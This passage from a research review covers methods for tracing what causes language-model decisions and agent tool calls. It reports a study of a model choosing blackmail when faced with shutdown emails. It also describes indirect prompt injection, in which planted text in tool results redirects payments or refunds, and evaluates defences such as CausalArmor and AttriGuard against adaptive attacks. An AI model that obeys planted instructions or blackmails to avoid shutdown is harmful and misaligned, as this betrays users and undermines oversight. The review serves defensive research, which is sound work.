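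The result shows that writing such a sentence made little difference to the decision. The threat of shutdown may still have mattered, since every rerun contained the emails about it, and testing its effect would require changing those emails. The model may also have had a motive that it never wrote down. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation, because a model's internal processing may differ from its text.

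They also compared ways of adding a sentence. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models or other runs, and others were the model's own, generated at that point with the intended meaning. The first two kinds usually had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. Within the next 128 characters, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of its own. The sentences also differed in content, which may account for some of the gap. Still, if a handwritten edit doesn't change the agent's action, that is weak evidence that the reasoning has no influence.

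### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

Resampling can also reveal the effects of an input that the reasoning doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues selected 40 multiple-choice questions for which a hint made a model give the hinted answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one run in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, generated 100 continuations, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

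As more sentences from the hinted reasoning were copied into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often, usually without a jump at any single sentence. The copied text was therefore enough to lead the model to that answer without the hint. But reasoning that ends in answer B will tend to favour B even if nobody gave a hint, so the rise doesn't show how much the hint itself contributed. The finding that hinted models wrote "Wait" 30% less often is more specific to the hint, because it compares reasoning with and without it.

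In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job candidates to an interview. The résumés stayed the same except for the names, which suggested different genders and ethnicities. The reasoning almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity. In a regression, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and White men. This result was significant for five of the eight résumés. A regression gives weaker causal evidence than rerunning the model.

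The same experiment shows why rerunning is necessary. When the reasoning contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" 99% of the time. But the sentence had almost no causal effect, because the reasoning before it had already determined the decision.

### When an agent's preferred action settles

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an action forms during reasoning. Their agent, based on the open model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a 9 × 9 grid, where it has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it receives the whole grid as text, reasons, and then chooses left, right, up or down.

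The researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, asked the agent for an immediate move, and recorded the probability of each move. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes.

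In 753 decisions, the reasoning also contained a sentence that clearly stated the final choice. The preferred move had nearly always stopped changing before this sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier. However, we can tell when it stopped changing only after seeing the rest of the reasoning. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move still changed afterwards 8.9% of the time.

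To test the influence of the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The move that the reasoning had originally led to had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move originally chosen for the grid. Telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its preferred move in only 5.8% of cases.

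Adding a single sentence could also change the move. When the sentence stated that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched in every case where the probability of its eventual move had been below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability had been at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so part of the effect of any edit may come from the interruption rather than the edit's content.

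Changing the model's internal activations had much less effect. The researchers could use the activations for up to 12 of the latest tokens to predict fairly well how decided the agent was. But adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern. Replacing all the activations in this window with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer tested. Information that researchers can read from a model may therefore give them little control over its action, although other edits might work better.

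The agent also made bad moves when the model's answers were correct. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. Of 682 changes in its preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether its reports about its surroundings were correct.

These experiments all made the agent choose immediately, so they show how strongly a piece of text affects its current preference. They don't show whether the agent would have noticed and corrected the change if it had continued reasoning.

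### Recovery from a changed step

Reasoning models often correct such changes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took reasoning that had led nine models to correct answers. They altered it at one of five points and had the model that wrote it continue from there eight times. The seven kinds of change included random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact and an incorrect step.

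In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the correct answer. Early changes did more harm, and the smallest model recovered least well. After a change, the models often expressed doubt with words such as "Wait". Recovering from an inserted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

Surprisingly, paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in this more confident style. An investigator who rewrites a step to remove one fact may therefore also change how carefully the agent reasons afterwards.

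Models without special training in reasoning recover less reliably. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed one step and made such a model continue from it. The error carried through to the answer in 22% of cases on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 41% on the reasoning test BBH. Errors carried through less often in a model trained for reasoning, which checked its own work. The study by von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all nine models could solve, so the models probably had other ways to reach the right answer. An agent choosing between two acceptable actions may have less reason to return to its original choice.

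If a model usually recovers from a changed step, the change has a small total effect on the action even when it has a large effect on the next few sentences. The total effect is the relevant measure of whether the step determined the action, but a small total effect doesn't mean the model ignored the step.

### Changing one step and running the rest again

An agent's run also contains tool calls and their results. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a program that changes one step of a recorded run and lets the agent carry on from there. It offers five interventions:

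- Let the agent choose its action again from the same state.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace a tool result.
- Edit the history.
- Switch to another model from that step onwards.

The program repeats the rest of the run several times and records how often the outcome is bad. It reports each result with a confidence interval.

Its main way of finding the responsible step is to let the agent choose again. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If the agent would make the same decision half the time, the reruns might look like this:

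| Step from which the agent runs again | Share of runs with a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 0.5 |
| Deciding on a refund | 0.5 |
| Issuing the refund | 1 |
| Writing the confirmation | 1 |

The lookup appears as influential as the decision because re-running the agent from the lookup also repeats the decision. Shah therefore selects the last step at which choosing again has a statistically clear effect. In this example, that step is the decision, after which the agent always issues the refund.

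The step this rule selects depends partly on the number of runs. If choosing again at the third step would prevent 2% of refunds, the rule would still select the decision after a small number of runs, but would select the third step after enough of them. The rule also fails if the agent would always make the same choice. If the hidden instruction worked every time, every row in the table would be 1 and no step would qualify, although deleting the instruction might prevent the refund. Letting the agent choose again measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that step. To measure the influence of an input, the investigator has to change the input, for instance by editing the history, and run the agent again.

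Shah also uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that cause a failure together. For each set of steps, the program keeps the recorded actions in that set, lets the agent choose the others again, and measures how often the outcome is bad. In one simulated test, a failure required two particular steps to go wrong, and each had a 0.3 probability of going wrong when rerun. Keeping both recorded mistakes makes failure certain, while rerunning both steps gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two steps therefore share the difference of 0.91 equally, or 0.455 each. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Scoring the steps separately would give 0.91 for the first, because rerunning it also reruns the second, and 0.70 for the second. These scores add up to 1.61, far more than the 0.91 to be shared.

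In another simulation, the program correctly identified which of three steps was decisive. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are known, but not how often the program finds the right step in real agents' runs. Shah notes that language models that simply read a transcript identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time on the benchmark Who&When, but doesn't report the program's score on it.

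*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to write a corrected version of a step, then re-runs all the later steps. If the task now succeeds, the method counts the step as responsible for the failure. This finds steps where a correction would have helped, but a late step might be counted as responsible because its correction repairs an earlier mistake.

Rerunning also requires restoring the agent's situation exactly. A real payment can't be repeated a hundred times, so Shah uses simulated tools. Commercial models may give different outputs for the same input even at their least random setting, so the program reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. *RESCUE* (2026), which restarts robots' policies from saved states, similarly uses a comparison only if the restored state reproduces the original run.

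### Random variation and the number of runs

If an action occurs in half of all runs, the standard error of its estimated probability is 18 percentage points with 8 runs and 5 points with 100. Reliably distinguishing a 50% probability from a 52% one takes about 10,000 runs with the input and 10,000 without it. Estimated KL divergences can also be above zero by chance. If the action has a 50% probability in each of two batches of 100 runs, the estimated divergence between them averages about 0.01, so values as low as those for self-preservation are compatible with no effect.

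Scoring every sentence takes a lot of computation. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 runs per sentence, each solution needs 14,400 runs, or about 30 million tokens if the average continuation is half as long as the solution. Testing one input's influence on one action takes far fewer runs. For the résumés, Macar and colleagues reduced the computation by generating only one continuation from each sentence. They used 500 runs for each version of a résumé and averaged over similar sentences. This method can estimate typical effects but doesn't explain an individual decision.

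More runs don't remove every source of variation. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses reruns to train coding agents, doubling the number of alternatives tried at each step improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 21%. It would have improved by 41% if the random choice of alternatives had been the only source of noise.

When only a few runs are available, *RESCUE* estimates the success rate deliberately low instead of using the observed share of successes. This reduces the risk that a few lucky runs lead to the conclusion that a robot can recover.

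Using the same random numbers in both versions of a run can reduce the noise. A language model can choose a token by adding a random number from a particular distribution to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records these numbers, changes the prompt and uses them again, so any difference in the text comes from the new prompt. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shares them between two models to compare the models more fairly.

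This also determines what would have happened on the same occasion with a different input, provided the policy really chooses in this way. The chance that the braking robot would also have braked with its sensor off is then exactly 1 in 9, when it could otherwise be anything from 0 to 1 in 9. In a longer run, the two texts soon diverge, and the same random number then applies to a different choice in each. Shah leaves this problem to future work, so the program scores single steps by their total effects and doesn't separate out their direct effects.

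## Using influence scores to detect hijacked tool calls

A language-model agent reads web pages, emails and documents in the same stream of text as its user's request, and it can't reliably tell information from instructions. Someone who controls part of that text can plant instructions in it that make the agent, for example, send money or private files to the wrong person. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*, because the attacker never writes to the agent directly.

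Many defences search incoming text for planted instructions. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AttriGuard* that such filters often miss attacks with unfamiliar wording. Other defences clean or restrict all outside text, which slows the agent down and makes it less useful. Influence scores seemed to offer an alternative because they depend on what led to the action, not on how the text looks. For example, the user's request should have the most influence on a payment the user asked for, while planted text should have the most influence on a payment it caused.

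### CausalArmor

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, built a safeguard on this expectation. It checks only *privileged* actions, which have serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or running a program. Before the agent carries out such an action, CausalArmor calculates a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each tool result, and divides it by the number of tokens in the action. The result measures each input's support for the action. If U is the user's request and S is a tool result, CausalArmor flags S when

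support(S) > support(U) − τ

With τ set to 0, this flags any tool result that has more influence on the action than the user's request does. Raising τ flags more results.

A second language model then rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep the facts. CausalArmor also hides any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the text, because the agent may already have accepted the planted instruction in that reasoning. The agent then chooses its action again. Hiding the reasoning lowered the average success rate of attacks from 1.75% to 0.29%.

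Most commercial models don't report the log-probability of a given action, so a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, calculates the scores. The slides for a conference talk on the method, *Causal Armor* (2026), list as an open question how well a small model's scores represent a larger one's. Kim and colleagues instead tested whether small models could catch attacks, and those with more than 8 billion parameters caught most of them. This is good evidence that the safeguard works, but it doesn't show that the scores measure influence on the agent's own model.

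The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table shows results for the benchmark's standard attack, and for the same kinds of task without an attack:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without / with CausalArmor | Ordinary tasks solved, without / with | Time on ordinary tasks, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% / 0.6% | 53.6% / 56.3% | 1.30 |
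| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% / 0.0% | 89.4% / 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% / 0.1% | 92.8% / 86.6% | 1.22 |

PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result, stopped about as many of these attacks. But agents that used it solved only 41% to 77% of the ordinary tasks and took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as undefended agents. In a harder test, another language model adapted its attacks to the conversation. CausalArmor lowered their success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks solved fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

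Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds:

P(success) ≤ T · M · e^−(β + γ)

Here T is the number of steps and M is the number of possible malicious actions. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action without the outside text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to this preference. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. But the proof assumes that cleaning works, and it doesn't show that a high influence score identifies an attack.

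The benchmark results don't show how often the influence score raises false alarms, because a safeguard can perform well even with many of them. If CausalArmor flags a harmless tool result, the rewriting model may keep all the facts the agent needs, so the agent can still complete its task.

### AttriGuard

He and colleagues take a different approach, which separates two ways in which outside text can influence an agent. It can inform the agent, for instance by supplying a flight number, or it can direct the agent by telling it what to do. Legitimate tool calls often need the information but should not depend on the direction. They define the *control effect* of outside text on a tool call c as

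CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H₀)

where H₀ is the same history with outside text that still informs the agent but no longer directs it. This differs from a leave-one-out score only in its baseline. They also measure how strongly outside text can steer the agent in general, using the KL divergence between the agent's tool-call distributions given H and H₀.

AttriGuard doesn't calculate either quantity, because commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities and nobody can construct H₀ exactly. Instead, a language model rewrites the outside text. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and turns instructions to the reader into third-person statements about what the text contains. AttriGuard then runs the agent again with the rewritten text, keeping the user's request and the agent's earlier actions the same. It compares the original tool call with the calls in the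 new run:

- If the agent no longer uses the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
- If the agent makes the same call with the same details, AttriGuard allows it.
- If the agent uses the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.

In tests on AgentDojo with four kinds of attack, none succeeded against agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 when the defence was used. Without a defence, about 16% succeeded on average. With the defence, the Gemini agent solved 67.4% of ordinary tasks, up from 57.6%, while the Llama agent solved 54.4%, down from 59.8%. The average time per task roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama.

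He and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise its attacks up to 200 times in each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% for the other defences they tested this way. Allowing 500 attempts with Gemini didn't raise the success rate against AttriGuard.

The result of the comparison depends on how thoroughly AttriGuard rewrites the text. In one test, a milder version that only simplified code-like structures let 12.2% of attacks succeed, while the standard version let none succeed. But the agent solved 76.5% of ordinary tasks with the milder version, compared with 70.6% with the standard one. Stronger rewriting probably removes some of the information that legitimate calls need.

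AttriGuard doesn't cover tasks in which the user lets outside content decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list in a file. The agent is then supposed to follow the list, and no influence score can show whether the list is genuine. He et al. excluded 62 of 944 attack cases for this reason or because the attack involved no tool call. They also warn of false alarms in long tasks, where every legitimate call has to pass the test, and suggest asking the user to confirm flagged calls instead of blocking them.

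### One transfer, two sources for the account number

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that an authorised action depends mainly on the user's request. In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. If the user doesn't give Alice's account number, the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The transfer then depends on the tool's result, even though the user chose the recipient.

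Here is how CausalArmor's score could work out, with invented numbers. The tool call has 20 tokens and includes a ten-digit account number. A model that had to guess the number would give it a log-probability of about −23, because each digit has a probability of 1 in 10. Whichever source supplies the number therefore gets about 23 units of support. Suppose that the rest of the call, such as the choice of recipient and the amount, accounts for another 12:

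| Situation | Support from the user's request | Support from the tool result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives Alice's number | 35 / 20 = 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| The tool supplies Alice's number | 12 / 20 = 0.60 | 23 / 20 = 1.15 | −0.55 |
| Planted text redirects the money to Mallory | 4 / 20 = 0.20 | 31 / 20 = 1.55 | −1.35 |

A lower difference looks more like an attack. With τ at 0, CausalArmor flags any difference below zero, so it would flag both the second and third transfers. The difference falls by 2.3 when the agent looks up the number but still makes the same transfer to Alice. It falls by only another 0.8 when the agent sends the money to Mallory instead.

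The score in the second row measures influence correctly. The agent couldn't have made the transfer without the tool's result, so a sound leave-one-out score for that result has to be high. But it would be a mistake to treat the high score as evidence of an attack.

Ahad and colleagues tested this with 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Each case had one version in which the user gave a necessary value and one in which a legitimate tool supplied it. The value, the user's permission, the action and its intended effect stayed the same. They also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as a transfer to Mallory. Two models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, calculated the scores:

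| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when a tool supplied the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases in which this made the action look more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average difference between the unauthorised and authorised actions when both relied on a tool | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the unauthorised action looked more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
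| Cases in which the harmless change moved the score further | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

Support from the user's request fell and support from the tool rose in every case. The value that had moved accounted for nearly all of the change (99.7% with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma). With τ at 0, the harmless change turned "allow" into "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

The score still helps detect attacks, since unauthorised actions scored worse on average. In the invented example, setting τ to −1 would flag the transfer to Mallory and allow both transfers to Alice. But no single threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions across the 24 cases. The thresholds that raised no false alarms caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

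The same pattern appeared in AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The user's request had more influence than any tool result in 75.0% of privileged actions when the user had given the necessary value, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to get it from a tool. This comparison covers only 19 actions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction in tasks carried out by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those intervals included zero.

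Kim and colleagues found that the user's request has the most influence overall in ordinary tasks. Both findings can be true, because the overall result depends on how often users supply the details themselves. An agent whose users mostly give short requests and leave it to look up the rest would trigger more false alarms.

### How far the matched cases apply

Ahad and colleagues constructed the 24 cases, so their results don't show how often false alarms occur in everyday use. They also supplied the unauthorised actions for scoring instead of waiting for an agent to choose them, which makes the comparison precise but doesn't show which attacks would succeed.

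Ahad and colleagues had no access to CausalArmor's code, so they reconstructed its score from the published formulas. When they ran the whole safeguard with their reconstruction, 3.4% of attacks succeeded. Kim and colleagues had reported between 0.4% and 0.6% for the same agent model, depending on the attack, so the two versions aren't identical. The reconstruction also raised an alarm for 18 of 26 harmless actions, and each alarm added about 2.4 seconds. Ahad and colleagues don't claim that these alarms made the tasks fail.

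AttriGuard should in principle handle the transfer to Alice better. Its rewriting is meant to keep the account number, so the agent should make the same transfer again. But when Ahad and colleagues tested it on their 24 cases, it blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the result isn't evidence that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often, or that it distinguishes them from unauthorised ones.

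A test of complete tasks gave a more favourable result. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 tasks five times each with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The agent could continue after a blocked call. It did what the user had asked in 12 of the 13 runs in which AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but in none of the nine runs in which AttriGuard blocked an authorised one.

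### What shaped an action and what permitted it

*Authorisation* is a separate matter from influence: it depends on whether the user's instructions, or the rules that the agent works under, allowed the action. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) expresses the distinction as

Induced(c, O) ⇏ Permitted(c)

which means that outside text O can lead to a tool call c without giving the agent permission to make it. In one example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent needs a search result to identify the file, and this use of outside text serves the user's request. If the same search result asked for a copy to go to someone else, following it would go beyond what the user had allowed. The search result influences the agent in both cases.

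A value can come from a trusted source and still be unauthorised. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory instead of the manager's. There is no attack and the directory is trustworthy, but the user didn't authorise that recipient.

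Permission can also change while the action stays the same. For example, a refund may be allowed while an employee has authority to approve it, and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 such scenarios, each with two situations in which an action is allowed and two in which it is forbidden. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, approved all 80 permitted actions in the test set but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two other models that received the authorisation rules judged all 160 correctly. Telling the permitted actions from the forbidden ones required the record of who had permission.

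An agent's choices don't reliably show which sources have authority. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. Across 450 tasks, agents chose a different action in only 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence. Some of the unchanged actions may have been correct either way, but the statement's influence score would often have been similar whether or not its source had authority.

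Some newer safeguards therefore record permission separately. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), a planner that hasn't seen any outside text lists which tools may supply each critical value. For a flight booking, the flight number may come only from the flight search. The safeguard can then compare each value's actual source with the permitted one. For the transfer to Alice, such a list could allow the account number to come from the banking tool while leaving the choice of recipient to the user.

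Permission checks also make errors. Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 access requests whose correct answers came from existing permission software. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% correctly. But GPT-OSS Safeguard, one of the two models with a perfect score on the written scenarios, refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. It missed some permissions that followed only indirectly from the rules, such as an employee's right to view an expense claim she had submitted.
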